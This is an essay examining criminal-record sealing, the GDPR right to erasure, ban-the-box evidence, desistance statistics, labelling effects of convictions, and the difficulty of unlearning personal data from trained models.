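Sealing a record achieves little if private firms have already copied it. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this problem in December 2023, in two cases about SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. When a German court frees an insolvent person from their remaining debts, the discharge appears in a public register for six months. SCHUFA had copied these entries and kept them for three years. The Court held that a credit agency may not keep them longer than the public register does, because a discharge is meant to let the person take part in economic life again.

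The ruling applied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Its storage-limit rule lets organisations keep data that identify a person only for as long as their purpose requires. Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased in certain cases, such as when an organisation no longer needs the data. Neither rule sets a number of years, so a firm decides first how long it needs someone's data, and a regulator or court may later disagree.

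In a well-known 2014 precedent for this right, Mario Costeja González won a case against Google Spain over outdated information about his financial difficulties (Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi, 2025, *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*). Google had to remove the links from searches for his name, but the newspaper could leave its pages online. Dana could use Article 17 to ask a streaming platform to erase its record of her cocktail years, but not to make the police erase their record of her burglary, because police files come under a separate EU law.

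Some records that people want to leave behind involve no wrongdoing. Under an EU directive on consumer credit, insurers may not use a past cancer diagnosis in insurance tied to a loan once a set time has passed since treatment ended. Each country chooses the time, up to 15 years, and must apply the rule from 20 November 2026. The directive doesn't cover mortgages, but in Ireland a new legal right will protect mortgage applicants who have been free of cancer for five years. It will replace a voluntary code that some insurers had failed to adopt, according to The Irish Times' *New law to provide greater certainty for cancer survivors seeking mortgage protection* (2026).

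Voxeurop's *The right to be forgotten after cancer* prematurely announces the end of post-cancer discrimination in Europe. The Brussels Times' *EU debates ‘Right to be Forgotten’ for cancer survivors facing financial barriers* (2026) reports that the European Commission opened a consultation in late September on whether survivors should have a right to be forgotten for services such as insurance and mortgages.

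Some cancers rarely come back after five years and others can return after fifteen, so an insurer could price each survivor's risk more accurately than a fixed term allows. The fixed term spreads the cost of less accurate pricing over all customers so that survivors can borrow under ordinary conditions. People can support this without believing that every survivor's risk has returned to normal.

The EU's AI Act takes almost the opposite approach to crime. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit an offence based solely on a profile of them or on their personality traits or characteristics. The Act's preamble gives nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car as examples. The ban doesn't apply to systems that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. The Act regulates but doesn't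 ban tools that assess past criminal behaviour. So it lets officials use Ray's record but not judge him purely by the kind of person he resembles. Laws that seal records remove the evidence about him as an individual and may leave employers with little to judge him by except that resemblance.

### Whether removing a record helps people find work

The most encouraging evidence comes from Michigan, where J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr studied people who had applied to have a conviction set aside, or expunged. Within a year of an expungement, recipients' wages were more than 22% above what their earlier path would have predicted, mostly because people without work found jobs and people with a little work found more. Recipients also had very low rates of later crime. But only 6.5% of people obtained an expungement within five years of becoming eligible.

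These people were unusual in having stayed out of trouble for years, completed a demanding application and persuaded a judge. Comparing their wages with their own earlier trend accounts for lasting differences between them and other people, such as education. It doesn't rule out that they applied just when they had decided to look for a better job, and would have earned more anyway. Their low crime rates also don't show that expungement prevents crime, since judges would have tried to choose people who were already unlikely to reoffend.

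Agan and colleagues avoided this problem by studying removals that nobody had to apply for. They linked criminal records from Maryland, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and one Texas county to federal tax records, and found that formal employment fell sharply around the time of a charge and stayed lower, even when the charge didn't lead to a conviction. In a survey, hiring managers also said they would be much less likely to hire someone with a drug or theft charge, even one that ended without a conviction.

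They then looked for a recovery when the record disappeared, in three ways:

- For people with only non-convictions, they compared employment just before and just after the seven-year limit on reporting.
- For people with convictions, they did the same in Maryland, where the limit covers convictions too, and compared the results with states that have no such limit.
- In Pennsylvania, they compared people whose charges the state had sealed automatically with people who had missed the first round because they owed fines or fees.

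On average, they found no improvement in employment in any of the three. Background-check companies ignoring the law is unlikely to be the reason, since one large company's data on more than 11 million charges contained no non-convictions older than seven years. Studies of sealing records in New Zealand and restricting access to them in Massachusetts also found no gain in employment.

The exception was gig work through online platforms, such as driving for a ride-sharing firm, which rose from a very low level. Agan and colleagues think this is because gig platforms check criminal records but mostly ignore employment histories, while other employers see the gap in employment that the record caused. Suppose Dana lost two years of work because employers saw her burglary conviction. Sealing it now would remove it from background checks, but she would still have to explain the two years. In Pennsylvania,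 sealing came too late to help even people whose charges were only 18 months old.

Agan and colleagues compare this with experiments on medical debt. Cancelling debts more than a year old did not improve people's finances or mental health, but when a hospital cancelled bills before patients went home, those patients later used more health care. If records work the same way, when a record disappears may matter more than whether it eventually does.

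The Michigan result could still be true. If 6.5% of eligible people gained 22% and nobody else gained anything, average wages would rise by only about 1.4%, which would be easy to miss in a study of averages. People who apply also know that their record is gone and may look for better work because of it, while people whose records are sealed automatically may never find out. The tax records also leave out benefits that might matter more to some people than a job, such as being able to rent a flat.

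### Employers who can't see a record

"Ban the box" laws, named for the box on job applications that asks about convictions, typically stop employers from asking until later in the hiring process. Employers can still look at the record then. Supporters hope that an applicant who gets an interview can make a good impression before the record comes up.

In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, Agan and Starr tested the effect of laws that removed questions about criminal records from job applications. They sent about 15,000 online applications from invented young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after such laws took effect there in 2015. Each employer was sent a pair of applications, one from a black applicant and one from a white applicant, and the researchers decided at random whether each man had a felony conviction. Where the form asked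 about records, employers were 63% more likely to call applicants without a conviction. But at companies that had to remove the question, white applicants received 7% more calls than similar black applicants before the law and 43% more afterwards.

White men with convictions gained most, because employers now seemed to assume that they had none. Black men with convictions gained less, and black men without convictions lost. Agan and Starr think that employers were guessing from race and also exaggerating the real difference in conviction rates.

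Studies that use invented applicants can't measure actual employment, so other researchers have looked for effects there. *The unintended consequences of “ban the box”* (Doleac and Hansen, 2018) used a monthly government survey from 2004 to 2014 to compare places that adopted these laws at different times. It focused on men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, the group most likely to have been in prison recently. After a law took effect, black men in this group were 3.4 percentage points less likely to have a job. Hispanic men in the group were an estimated 2.3 points less likely to have one, but the statistical support for that result was weaker. Older black men without degrees became more likely to have a job, which suggests that employers were avoiding likely ex-prisoners and not simply black applicants.

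Later work has weakened this finding. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, a US Census Bureau working paper, corrects errors in how Doleac and Hansen recorded the laws. The estimate from the monthly survey barely changes, but a much larger survey, which should be better at detecting an effect of that size, now shows no clear effect.

Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, extended the analysis of the monthly survey to 2019. For young black men, they found a fall in employment of three to four points up to 2014, a rise of two points after that, and no statistically significant effect over the whole period. The early fall was associated with laws that covered only state government jobs. Those laws apply to too few jobs to plausibly cause so large a fall, so the link may be a coincidence. They conclude that the laws have neither helped nor harmed.

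These results don't contradict the experiment, which tracked applications to companies that had removed the box. The national surveys include many employers whom the laws didn't bind or who ignored them. In one study that Kaestner and Wang cite, 21% of businesses in the Minneapolis area still had the question on their forms after a law banned it. So there is good evidence that hiding records can make employers rely more on race when they choose whom to call, but only weak evidence that these laws have reduced black men's employment across the country.

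### Why hiding a record can bring back the group average

Employers don't need any dislike of a group to behave like this. Suppose that an employer worries about having to dismiss a new worker within a year. The chance is 20% for people with a record and 5% for people without one, whatever group they belong to. In group A, 40 of every 100 applicants have a record, and in group B, 10 do. If the employer can't see records but knows a person's group, the best estimate of the risk is

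share with a record × 20% + share without × 5%.

That gives 11% for everyone in group A and 6.5% for everyone in group B. The table shows how many of every 100 applicants would be acceptable to employers who tolerate a risk of up to 10% or 12%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Records visible, either limit | 60 | 90 |
| Records hidden, 10% limit | 0 | 100 |
| Records hidden, 12% limit | 100 | 100 |

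Under the stricter limit, hiding records helps the ten people in group B who have one but shuts out the 60 people in group A who don't. Everyone with a record benefits under the looser limit, and nobody loses a chance at the job. Employers with plenty of applicants can be stricter, which may be why Doleac and Hansen found larger losses when unemployment was high. Losses also grow when employers exaggerate how common records are. An employer who wrongly believed that 60 of every 100 people in group A had a record would put the group's risk at 14% and reject them all even under the looser limit.

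If developers delete the column for convictions and retrain a model, the training will unintentionally shift weight to other data that correlates with convictions, such as age, neighbourhood or a gap in employment. Dropping the column for race as well won't fully solve the problem, because several of the remaining inputs together may predict race quite well.

More information can therefore help people whom employers wrongly suspect. Doleac and Hansen cite a study by Wozniak, which found that black employment rose by 7% to 30% when employers required drug tests. The tests let applicants who didn't use drugs prove it, though many people had expected testing to hurt black applicants. An up-to-date risk estimate could help Dana in the same way, by showing an employer the five clean years that her conviction alone doesn't show.

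The National Employment Law Project (NELP), an American advocacy group, replies that the studies found racial discrimination but that ban-the-box is not to blame for it. Employers who turn away black applicants to avoid people with records are breaking the law, so NELP wants the government to enforce that law and keep ban-the-box. NELP is right that these employers are at fault, but whether its proposal solves the problem depends on enforcement, and rejected applicants rarely learn why nobody called. Software is easier to check because an auditor can send it thousands of applications that differ in one detail, much as Agan and Starr did with employers.

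Supporters of forgetting can also reply that ban-the-box is a poor test of their view, because the employer still expects to learn about the record eventually. The employer can avoid wasted interviews by passing over people who may have one. If a record has lapsed for good, the employer will never find it, and the people it belonged to may pose little more risk than anyone else. Suppose that of the 40 people in group A with records, 20 have old ones and a risk of 6%, and 20 have recent ones and a risk of 34%. If the law seals only the old records, group A has 80 people with no visible record. Their average risk is (60 × 5% + 20 × 6%) ÷ 80, or 5.25%, so even a strict employer has no reason to reject them.

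So employers have the least reason to fall back on group averages when the law seals records late, after risk has fallen. But if Agan and colleagues are right about gaps in employment, late sealing also does the least for people's careers. This conflict is sharpest for serious convictions, because early sealing would hide the record while the risk is greatest. It is milder for charges that ended without a conviction, because no court found that the person had done anything, and there is a good case for keeping those charges out of background checks from the start.

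### Deleting a record from a trained model

A record can affect a model in two ways, and people who ask for deletion may have either in mind. It can be an input, as when a tool uses Dana's conviction to score her. It can also be one of the thousands of past cases that developers used to set the tool's weights.

For a risk score, the input matters far more to the person than the training data does. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people with Dana's features reoffended, and a simple tool therefore scores her at 30%. If she was one of the 1,000 and didn't reoffend, deleting her from the training data changes the score to 300 ÷ 999, which is still 30.0% to the nearest tenth of a point. Deleting her conviction from the inputs could change her score a lot, even if the tool stayed the same. Resetting a recommender's feed or editing an assistant's memory also changes the inputs.

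Deleting many records from training data can harm the people who remain in it if the records deleted are those of people who didn't reoffend. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people with old burglary convictions reoffend. If the law then erases 600 of the other 900 from every database, a developer will find 100 reoffenders among the remaining 400 and estimate the risk for people with such convictions at 25% instead of 10%. One solution is to let statisticians keep the old cases without names, which the GDPR permits under safeguards, while barring anyone from using them to make decisions about the individuals.

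Language models raise a harder problem, because they can learn facts about particular people that are difficult to remove. If a model trained on a local newspaper's report of Dana's burglary, it might repeat the story to anyone who asks about her. The model has no entry for the story that someone could delete, because training spreads what it learned across a huge number of weights. Researchers working on "machine unlearning" try to remove the influence of chosen data from a model after training.

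The most reliable method is to remove the report from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. This produces the model that would have existed without the report, but it is usually too expensive for a large model. Developers can reduce the cost by training separate models on separate slices of the data and combining their answers, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them. Most research instead looks for approximate methods, which adjust the existing weights until the model behaves as if it had been retrained. Aslam and colleagues warn that these methods can leave traces that a skilled attacker could recover, and that removing information aggressively can make a model worse at unrelated tasks.

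Checking whether approximate unlearning has worked is also difficult. One test measures whether the model now does badly on questions about the deleted material. Another, called a membership inference attack, uses the model's behaviour to infer whether a particular text was in its training data. Passing these tests shows that known attacks fail, but a new attack may succeed. The tests often use artificial data, such as made-up facts, which may be easier to remove than a story that many websites repeat in different words.

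Developers can also leave the information in the model and use an instruction or a filter to keep it out of the answers. Aslam and colleagues treat this as a separate sense of forgetting, in which a system "knows" something but doesn't act on it. They argue that researchers should ask which sense would resolve the complaint of the person who wants something forgotten.

Britain's rule on spent convictions works much like a filter, since the police keep the record but most employers may not use it. That is enough for Dana if she only wants a fair chance at a job, but someone hiding from a violent former partner could be in danger if a clever question got past the filter even once.

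Even perfect unlearning may not help if the model can search the web. An assistant that has completely unlearned the burglary will still find the newspaper's report when somebody asks about Dana, unless the newspaper takes it down or the search engine stops returning it for her name.

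## How often offenders stop, and how long a record takes to show it

Fixed dates for clearing records and risk scores that fall the longer a person goes without offending both rest on assumptions about how soon people stop. Criminologists call this process desistance. Researchers cannot observe it directly, because a person who has gone ten years without an offence may still commit another. They instead track the hazard, which is the chance of a new offence among people who have not reoffended so far, and look for the point at which it becomes low.

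Blumstein and Nakamura cite a study of 962 people convicted of felonies in Essex County, New Jersey, in 1976 and 1977. It followed them for more than 20 years, and about 30% had no new arrest in that time. Half of the rest were arrested again within 2.2 years. But of the people who stayed out of trouble for ten years, only 3.3% had a new conviction in the next ten.

### First arrests in New York

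Blumstein and Nakamura used the records of more than 88,000 people arrested for the first time as adults in New York State in 1980. They focused on those arrested at 16, 18 or 20 for robbery, burglary or aggravated assault. For each later year, they calculated the probability that someone not yet rearrested would be arrested for anything except drink-driving.

They then compared this hazard with the arrest rate for everyone of the same age in the state, which is arrests at that age divided by residents of that age. The hazard starts well above the general rate and later drops below it. The table shows how many clean years passed before the two crossed.

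| First arrest for | Aged 16 | Aged 18 | Aged 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 8.5 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| Burglary | 4.9 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Aggravated assault | 4.9 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

Former offenders can reach the general population's level of risk more easily than it sounds, because that population includes people who committed crimes recently. At that point, their chance of a new arrest was still 9% to 10% a year. Among people with no arrests, the chance was below 3% even at 16, and it fell with age. So a man who committed a robbery at 18 and then had no arrests for 7.7 years was no more likely to be arrested than the average New Yorker of his age, but more than three times as likely as one with no record.

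The risk for people with a record came close to the risk for people without one but stayed higher, even after 20 years. An employer comparing the two groups therefore has to decide how much extra risk to accept. To come within a limit of five extra percentage points a year, someone first arrested at 18 needed 4.8 clean years after a property offence and 8.0 after a violent one.

Blumstein and Nakamura (2010), in *Potential of Redemption in Criminal Background Checks*, revised these estimates. They now counted only people whose first arrest led to a conviction, and they limited the ages to 19 to 30 because New York often seals the records of younger people. They also corrected the general arrest rate, which had counted someone with three arrests in a year as three people. For violent offences, the crossing time was 3.8 years for people aged 19 or 20 and 4.7 years for people aged 25 to 30.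 For property offences, it was 2.2 years for the younger group and 4.0 years for the older group.

In the first study, younger people took longer than older people to reach the same risk of arrest as others their age, but in the second they reached it sooner. The older group in the second study had a lower risk than the younger group, but its risk had further to fall because other people that age also had much lower arrest rates. When each group matched others its age, the older group's risk was about 5% a year and the younger group's was about 10%. An employer who ignored age and accepted anyone with a risk below 10% a year could hire people from the older group about two years after a violent offence, but would have to wait nearly five years for the younger group. The waiting time can therefore be very different depending on whether people are compared with others their age or with the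 level of risk a job allows.

Dana was 26 when she committed her burglary. Based on the New York figures, she would have matched other people her age after four years, or four and a half allowing for statistical error. After five clean years, an employer could treat her as an average 31-year-old.

The decline in the hazard is better established than the crossing times. When Blumstein and Nakamura repeated the analysis for people first arrested in 1985 and 1990, the hazards were close to those of the 1980 group, especially after about five years. The hazard in Florida started higher than in New York, but the two were almost the same after two and a half years. But in the same checks, the crossing time for young violent offenders was only 1 to 1.5 years, compared with 3.8 years in their main results. They found this surprisingly short and wanted to test it further. A crossing time depends on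 where two curves meet, so a small shift in either curve can change it a lot.

Leaving out arrests in other states is another source of error. Using FBI records, Blumstein and Nakamura found that including them raised the hazard by 10% to 100%, with the largest increases generally in later years. This hardly affects the comparison with the general population, because the hazard is falling steeply when it reaches the general population's level. It matters more in the comparison with people who have no record, where the two curves run almost parallel.

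In every group, most people reached the crossing point without a new arrest. The share ranged from 55% for violent offenders aged 19 or 20 to 70% for property offenders of the same age. These figures understate how many people eventually stop, because someone arrested again after two years counts as a failure even if they then go 20 years without another arrest.

### Men convicted of sexual offences

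Recorded reoffending falls with time even among sexual offenders, whom many people expect to remain dangerous for life. Hanson, Harris and colleagues (2017), in *Reductions in risk based on time offense free in the community*, combined 20 samples from several countries, 7,225 men in all, and followed some of them for as long as 25 years. In the first five years, 9.1% of the men had a new charge or conviction for a sexual offence. A further 4.1% had one in the next five years, then 2.9%, 2.0% and 0.3% in the five-year periods after that.

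Hanson and colleagues used men with criminal records but no sexual offences as a benchmark. A review of 11 studies covering 543,024 people found that between 1% and 2% of such men commit a first sexual offence within five years. Hanson and colleagues argue that once a man's five-year risk falls below 2%, there is no reason to manage him differently from other people with a record.

The time this takes depends heavily on his initial risk, which they measured with Static-99R, a ten-item score based on age, relationship history and criminal record. The table combines their results with the usual spread of scores at release, which Hanson (2023) gives in *Declaration of R. Karl Hanson*, a statement for a court case.

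| Risk at release | Share of men | New sexual offence during the study | Clean years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 5.7% | 1.9% | 0 |
| Below average | 18.2% | 3.6% | 3 to 6 |
| Average | 50.4% | 7.6% | 8 to 13 |
| Above average | 18.1% | 14.7% | 16 to 18 |
| Well above average | 7.6% | 27.5% | 21 or more |

These waiting times arise because each year without a new sexual offence cut the odds of one by about 12%, whatever the man's age or initial risk. Five such years roughly halve the odds (0.88⁵ ≈ 0.53), so each doubling of the initial risk adds about five years to the wait. A man with a five-year risk of 4% takes about five years to reach 2%, a man who starts at 8% takes about ten, and a man who starts at 16% takes about fifteen.

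Hanson, a paid expert in a legal challenge to Michigan's register of sex offenders, told the court that after 20 years without a new arrest for a sexual offence, none of these men poses more risk than other men. Evidence over such long periods is limited, and the 2017 study followed only 394 men for more than 20 years. One of them reoffended, which is reassuring, but the study's model still put men with the highest scores, under 4% of the original group, above the threshold after 21 years. The study of high-risk men described earlier found a flat hazard for the first ten years, which also gives reason to doubt that the steady decline applies to everyone.

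The changing mix of men in the study probably makes the decline look slower than it was. Almost half of the men followed for at least five years came from unselected samples, but only 6% of those followed for at least fifteen did. Officials had selected most of the others for treatment or because of their high risk.

### Reform-school boys at 70

The New York study stopped following people at their next arrest, so it can't show how a long criminal career ends. Laub and Sampson (2003), in *Shared Beginnings, Divergent Lives*, studied 500 men born in Boston in the late 1920s and 1930s, whom the courts had sent to reform school in the 1940s. The criminologists Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck had collected detailed information about them when they were boys. Laub and Sampson traced their criminal records up to the age of 70 and interviewed some of them.

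In a related paper, *Life-Course Desisters*, Sampson and Laub looked for a group of men whose offending stayed steady as they aged and found none. Crime eventually declined in every group, including those based on risk factors in childhood and adolescence. Neither family background nor differences between the boys predicted how their offending would develop over their lives.

That is a serious problem for anyone who would give people a lifelong score based on how they started. But a decline in every group doesn't mean every man stopped. These were also white men who entered adulthood around the post-war boom, when steady work was easier to find. Someone with the same record today may not stop at the same age.

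### Whether the curves show people changing

A falling hazard doesn't prove that anyone has changed, as the invented populations earlier showed, and that applies to the figures for sexual offenders too. Suppose 81% of the men had no risk from the day of their release, and the other 19% had a 12% chance of a new recorded sexual offence every year for life. This population would closely match the real results even though nobody in it ever changes.

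| Years since release | Men with a new sexual offence | Invented population |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.1% | 9.0% |
| 10 | 13.3% | 13.7% |
| 15 | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 17.5% |
| 25 | 18.5% | 18.2% |

Hanson and colleagues accept that some of the decline comes from high-risk men reoffending early and leaving the count. They doubt this explains all of it, because the decline was only slightly smaller when they accounted for initial scores. But Static-99R misses many differences between men, so a group with the same score could still be a mixture like the one in the table.

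They are more persuasive about what kind of change it would be, if the men did change. Treatment should have its greatest effect soon after release, so it can't easily explain a decline over decades. Ageing lowers the hazard by about 2% a year, far less than 12%. They suggest men gradually learn to make an honest life rewarding, and that each success makes the next one easier.

The Boston study provides better evidence of change because its men stayed in the sample however often they offended. A man with ten arrests before he was 25 and none after 40 wasn't low-risk all along, so something about him or his life had changed by 40, though his record can't show what.

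### Moving away

Some of the Boston men said they had needed to get away from their old neighbourhood and the people they knew there. In a talk for the National Institute of Justice, the sociologist David Kirk recalled that this was in the back of his mind when he began to think about Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005.

Comparing people who move after prison with people who go home is normally misleading, because those who move may already be more determined to stop offending. But Hurricane Katrina left many released prisoners no choice about moving. About half the prisoners from New Orleans used to return there on release, but only one in five did after the storm, according to Pacific Standard's *Start Sending Parolees to New Neighborhoods*.

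Kirk, in *A Natural Experiment on Residential Change and Recidivism*, used this disruption to estimate the effect of moving. As a simplified example, suppose 50 of every 100 people released went home before the storm and 20 did afterwards, so the storm moved 30 who would otherwise have gone home. Suppose also that the number who went back to prison fell by three per hundred across everyone released, whether or not they moved. If the storm affected returns to prison only by moving those 30 people, it must have cut their risk by 3 ÷ 30, or ten percentage points. Because this compares everyone released before the storm with everyone released after it, the estimate isn't biased by more determined people being more likely to move.

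Those figures are invented. *Moving away lowers re-incarceration risk for parolees*, a 2009 university press release, gives the actual result as a 15% lower likelihood of returning to prison in the first year, though it is unclear whether this is a relative reduction or a drop of 15 percentage points.

In *Residential change as a turning point in the life course of crime*, Kirk went on to examine whether moving away leads people to stop offending or only interrupts it. An estimated 46% of people who moved to a different parish (the Louisiana equivalent of a county) went back to prison within eight years, compared with 59% of those who returned home. If moving had only delayed their return to prison, most of that gap should have closed by then. Moving only to the next neighbourhood helped much less.

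The storm may also have affected these people in other ways, by disrupting the police and courts or creating work in rebuilding. But if the estimate is roughly right, part of the risk that a score attributes to a person comes from their surroundings. Ray might be a 60% risk near the men he used to rob with and a lower risk 100 miles away. Moving could lower his risk even if he stayed the same person, and the risk might rise again if he went home.

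### Marriage and jobs

In an article for The Society Pages, Laub and Sampson name family ties, jobs, and structured military or community service as possible turning points. The evidence on marriage comes from a study that followed the Boston men to the age of 32. According to Scholars Strategy Network's *John H. Laub*, the study found that the odds of crime were about 35% lower when a man was married than when the same man was not. If a man had a 20% chance of offending in a given year while single, his chance while married would be about 14%.

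Comparing each man with himself removes lifelong differences between men, but not differences in timing, because a man may marry just when he has started to settle down. The same doubt applies to work. In 2014 Torbjørn Skardhamar and Jukka Savolainen studied 783 Norwegian male repeat offenders who had found jobs. Most had stopped offending before they started work, and the job made no further difference. Fewer than 2% fitted the idea of a turning point, in which an active offender finds work and then offends much less.

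Jobs mattered somewhat more in one experiment. In the 1970s an American programme offered basic jobs to randomly chosen applicants with criminal records. The sociologist Christopher Uggen later found that the offer reduced crime among people aged 27 or over but had little effect on younger ones. He used the participants' own reports, which can include crimes the police missed. Perhaps a job helps mainly when someone is already tired of crime.

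A job predicts lower risk whether it causes people to stop offending or is a sign that they already have. But if the Norwegian pattern is typical, a tool that lowers Dana's score only when she finds work will usually do so some time after she has stopped offending.

### How people who stop describe themselves

In *Making Good* (2001), the criminologist Shadd Maruna compared the life stories of people in Liverpool who had given up crime with those of similar people who were still offending. Those still offending tended to feel doomed by poverty, addiction or their records, and saw little they could do about it. Those who had stopped believed they had always been decent underneath, that drugs or bad company had led them into crime, and that somebody's faith in them had helped them recover. Many wanted to give something back, for example by counselling young offenders.

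People whose behaviour has changed a lot often deny that they have changed at heart. If a system asked Dana whether she was a different person now, she might say no, and this could be a good sign.

Maruna's interviews can't show whether such a story helps people stop. Someone who has been out of trouble for three years has good reason to conclude that the offending was never really them. To find out which comes first, researchers would have to record people's stories while they were still offending and then see who stopped. Scoring people on their stories would also be a mistake, because anyone facing a parole board could learn to tell the right one.

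### What the records miss

A person who is still offending can have a clean record. If a man commits one offence a year and the police have a one-in-ten chance of catching him each time, his chance of a clean record is 59% after five years (0.9⁵) and 35% after ten.

Undetected crime is a particular worry with sexual offences, many of which victims never report. Hanson and colleagues reply that their conclusion rests on comparing two groups, so undetected crime distorts it only if the police catch one group more often than the other. They expect the police to catch known sexual offenders more often, because these men are obvious suspects. If so, the men would reach the threshold sooner than the study suggests. That assumption is plausible, but it can't show that any particular man has stopped.

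Relapse is common soon after release. Blumstein and Nakamura cite two studies of released American prisoners in which about two thirds of those rearrested within three years were rearrested in the first year. A few months without an arrest are therefore weak evidence that someone has stopped offending.

Time in prison does not count as clean time. In the New York data, young violent offenders with prison sentences had a lower hazard than the others for the first three years, probably because many of them were locked up. Ray has gone eight years without a robbery, but he spent them in prison, where he had few chances to commit one, so his count of clean years starts on the day he leaves.

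### How fast a score should fall

Under the reset principle, a person's score should fall automatically the longer they go without a new offence, and they should not have to prove that they have changed. Hanson and colleagues recommend automatic reductions for sexual offenders and an upper limit on how long any restrictions last.

The risk of reoffending does not fall at the same rate for everyone. For sexual offences, halving the risk every five offence-free years fits the evidence reasonably well. In RAND's figures for first misdemeanours, halving took about eight years, but the risk was low to begin with. Most decisions require knowing how long a person takes to reach an acceptable risk, which depends on the starting risk as well as the rate of decline. A rule that ignores the starting risk, such as the seven-year ban on some convicted people working in secure areas of American ports,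 will be too long for some and too short for others. Blumstein and Nakamura found no sign that anyone had based the seven years on data.

Better information could justify lowering some people's risk scores faster. Hanson and colleagues think officials could tell much sooner which men have stopped offending by looking at how well they are living in the community. They cite studies in which men who left prison with good plans for housing, work and friendships reoffended less, even after the researchers allowed for other risk factors. Without such information, a score can fall only at the average rate for people with similar records.

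People who pass a threshold could also receive a certificate of rehabilitation. Blumstein and Nakamura suggest that more states issue these certificates, using the crossing times as a guide. A certificate adds favorable information to a record without deleting the conviction, so employers have less reason to guess from race who has been convicted.

A new offence should raise the score again, though not always to where it began. In the study of sexual offenders, a new nonsexual offence raised the odds of a later sexual one by 55%, which cancels the reduction from about 3.3 clean years. A man convicted of theft after eight years without a sexual offence would then have the same risk of committing one as a man with a little under five clean years. A tool that reset him to zero would overstate that risk by ignoring nearly five clean years.

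## Whether labels and risk scores keep people offending

Courts or police had already labelled everyone in these follow-up studies an offender, and some of them might have stopped offending sooner without that label. A labelling effect is the causal effect of an official label on later behaviour. If this effect is large, earlier labels cause some of the reoffending that risk scores predict, and the scores themselves may cause more.

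A person's record can get worse after she is labelled for three reasons. The label itself may change how she behaves. Dana, for example, might come to think of herself as a burglar and see no point in stopping. The way others treat her because of the label may also make her more likely to offend, for instance if employers turn her down or a court locks her up. Or the police may watch her more closely and catch her doing things they would miss in her neighbours, so her record gets worse even though her behaviour doesn't. Hiding her conviction from employers might solve the second problem but wouldn't affect the third.

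### Avoiding a felony conviction

Florida law lets judges put people on probation for a felony without formally convicting them. These people keep their civil rights and can lawfully say they have no felony conviction. In *Labeling of Convicted Felons and Its Consequences for Recidivism*, Chiricos, Barrick and colleagues (2007) tested whether being labelled a felon made reoffending more likely among 95,919 people who received probation in Florida between 2000 and 2002. Judges had withheld the conviction for about 60% of them, according to Florida State University's *When criminal label closes doors, felons more likely to re-offend*. Overall, 19% reoffended within two years, and the rate was higher among those formally convicted, even after the researchers allowed for differences in people's backgrounds and counties.

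But judges choose whom to spare a conviction, and they know things about defendants that aren't in the records. Suppose that 50 of 100 defendants have a steady home life and a 15% risk of reoffending, the other 50 have a chaotic home life and a 25% risk, and the records don't show who is in which group. If judges spare 40 of the first group and 20 of the second, about 18% of those they spare will reoffend (11 of 60), compared with 22.5% of those they convict (9 of 40). Convictions would then appear to increase reoffending even if they had no effect.

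Mueller-Smith and Schnepel (2020), in *Diversion in the Criminal Justice System*, largely avoid this problem. They found two dates when a defendant's chance of avoiding a conviction in Harris County, Texas, which includes most of Houston, changed abruptly for reasons unrelated to the defendant. Courts there can defer a conviction. The defendant admits guilt and serves probation, and the judge dismisses the case if the defendant completes it.

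In September 1994, a new penal code made prosecutors reluctant to offer deferrals for minor drug and property felonies, and the share of first-time defendants who avoided a conviction fell by 24 percentage points. In November 2007, voters narrowly rejected a plan for a larger jail. The courts then began to let more low-risk defendants avoid a conviction, apparently in response to criticism that they locked up too many people, and the share rose by 18 points. Defendants just before and just after each date were similar in age, sex, race and number of past misdemeanours.

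Most defendants would have had the same outcome on either side of the date, so the researchers scaled up the difference, as Kirk did with the hurricane. Avoiding a conviction cut the chance of a new one within ten years by about 30 percentage points in the 1994 group and 26 in the 2007 group, roughly halving it. Employment rose by 18 points in the first group and 15 in the second, though the second figure was not statistically significant. In the 1994 group, the benefits were still growing after 20 years.

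Differences in supervision and prison time can't easily explain the 1994 result. Defendants who lost the chance of a deferral were typically convicted and put on probation, and those who got a deferral served the same kind of probation. The two groups also spent similar amounts of time behind bars over the next five years. Lost jobs are a better explanation, since people who avoided a conviction seemed to gain most in industries that employ few people with felony records, such as finance and health care. A conviction may also change how people see themselves, but court and wage records don't measure that.

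A clean record probably doesn't explain the whole benefit, though Mueller-Smith and Schnepel think it is the main cause. Only about 40% of deferrals in the 1994 group ended in a dismissal, and about two thirds of similar defendants with a conviction later got another. Even if a clean record had stopped all of those 40% from reoffending, the reconviction rate would have fallen by about 27 points (40% × 67%), slightly less than the drop they found. The others may have benefited from a few years of looking for work without a conviction, or from the threat of a sentence for the original offence if they broke their probation terms. The researchers couldn't find a difference between deferrals and outright dismissals, which carry no such threat, but that comparison relies on strong assumptions.

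In Texas, the benefits were largest for young black men with misdemeanour records. In Florida, a conviction seemed to matter more for women, white people and people with no conviction before age 30. Chiricos suggests that these groups had more to lose. The Texas finding deserves more weight, because the Florida pattern could have come from how judges chose whom to spare a conviction.

Closer monitoring of people with felony records could explain part of the Texas result. Mueller-Smith and Schnepel got similar estimates from jail bookings, charges and convictions, so prosecutors' habits probably don't explain it. But if the police stop people with felony records more often, all three measures will rise. Monitoring is a weaker explanation for the change in employment, unless the extra arrests made people lose their jobs.

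A newer study, *Conviction, Incarceration, and Recidivism* (2025), used about two decades of felony cases in Virginia to separate the effect of a conviction from that of incarceration. Compared with a dismissal, a conviction without incarceration led to a large and lasting rise in new felony charges. Adding incarceration to a conviction temporarily reduced new charges, as one would expect while people are in prison. But many people with convictions were also on probation, while those with dismissals were not, so this comparison separates the effect of the label from that of supervision less well than the Texas one does.

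Lighter treatment doesn't always reduce crime. *Second chance*, Mueller-Smith and Schnepel's summary of their work, cites a 2015 study by Hansen that found evidence that harsher punishment deterred people arrested for drunk driving from doing it again. A conviction could in principle deter people too, but in Texas any such effect was much smaller than the harm from conviction.

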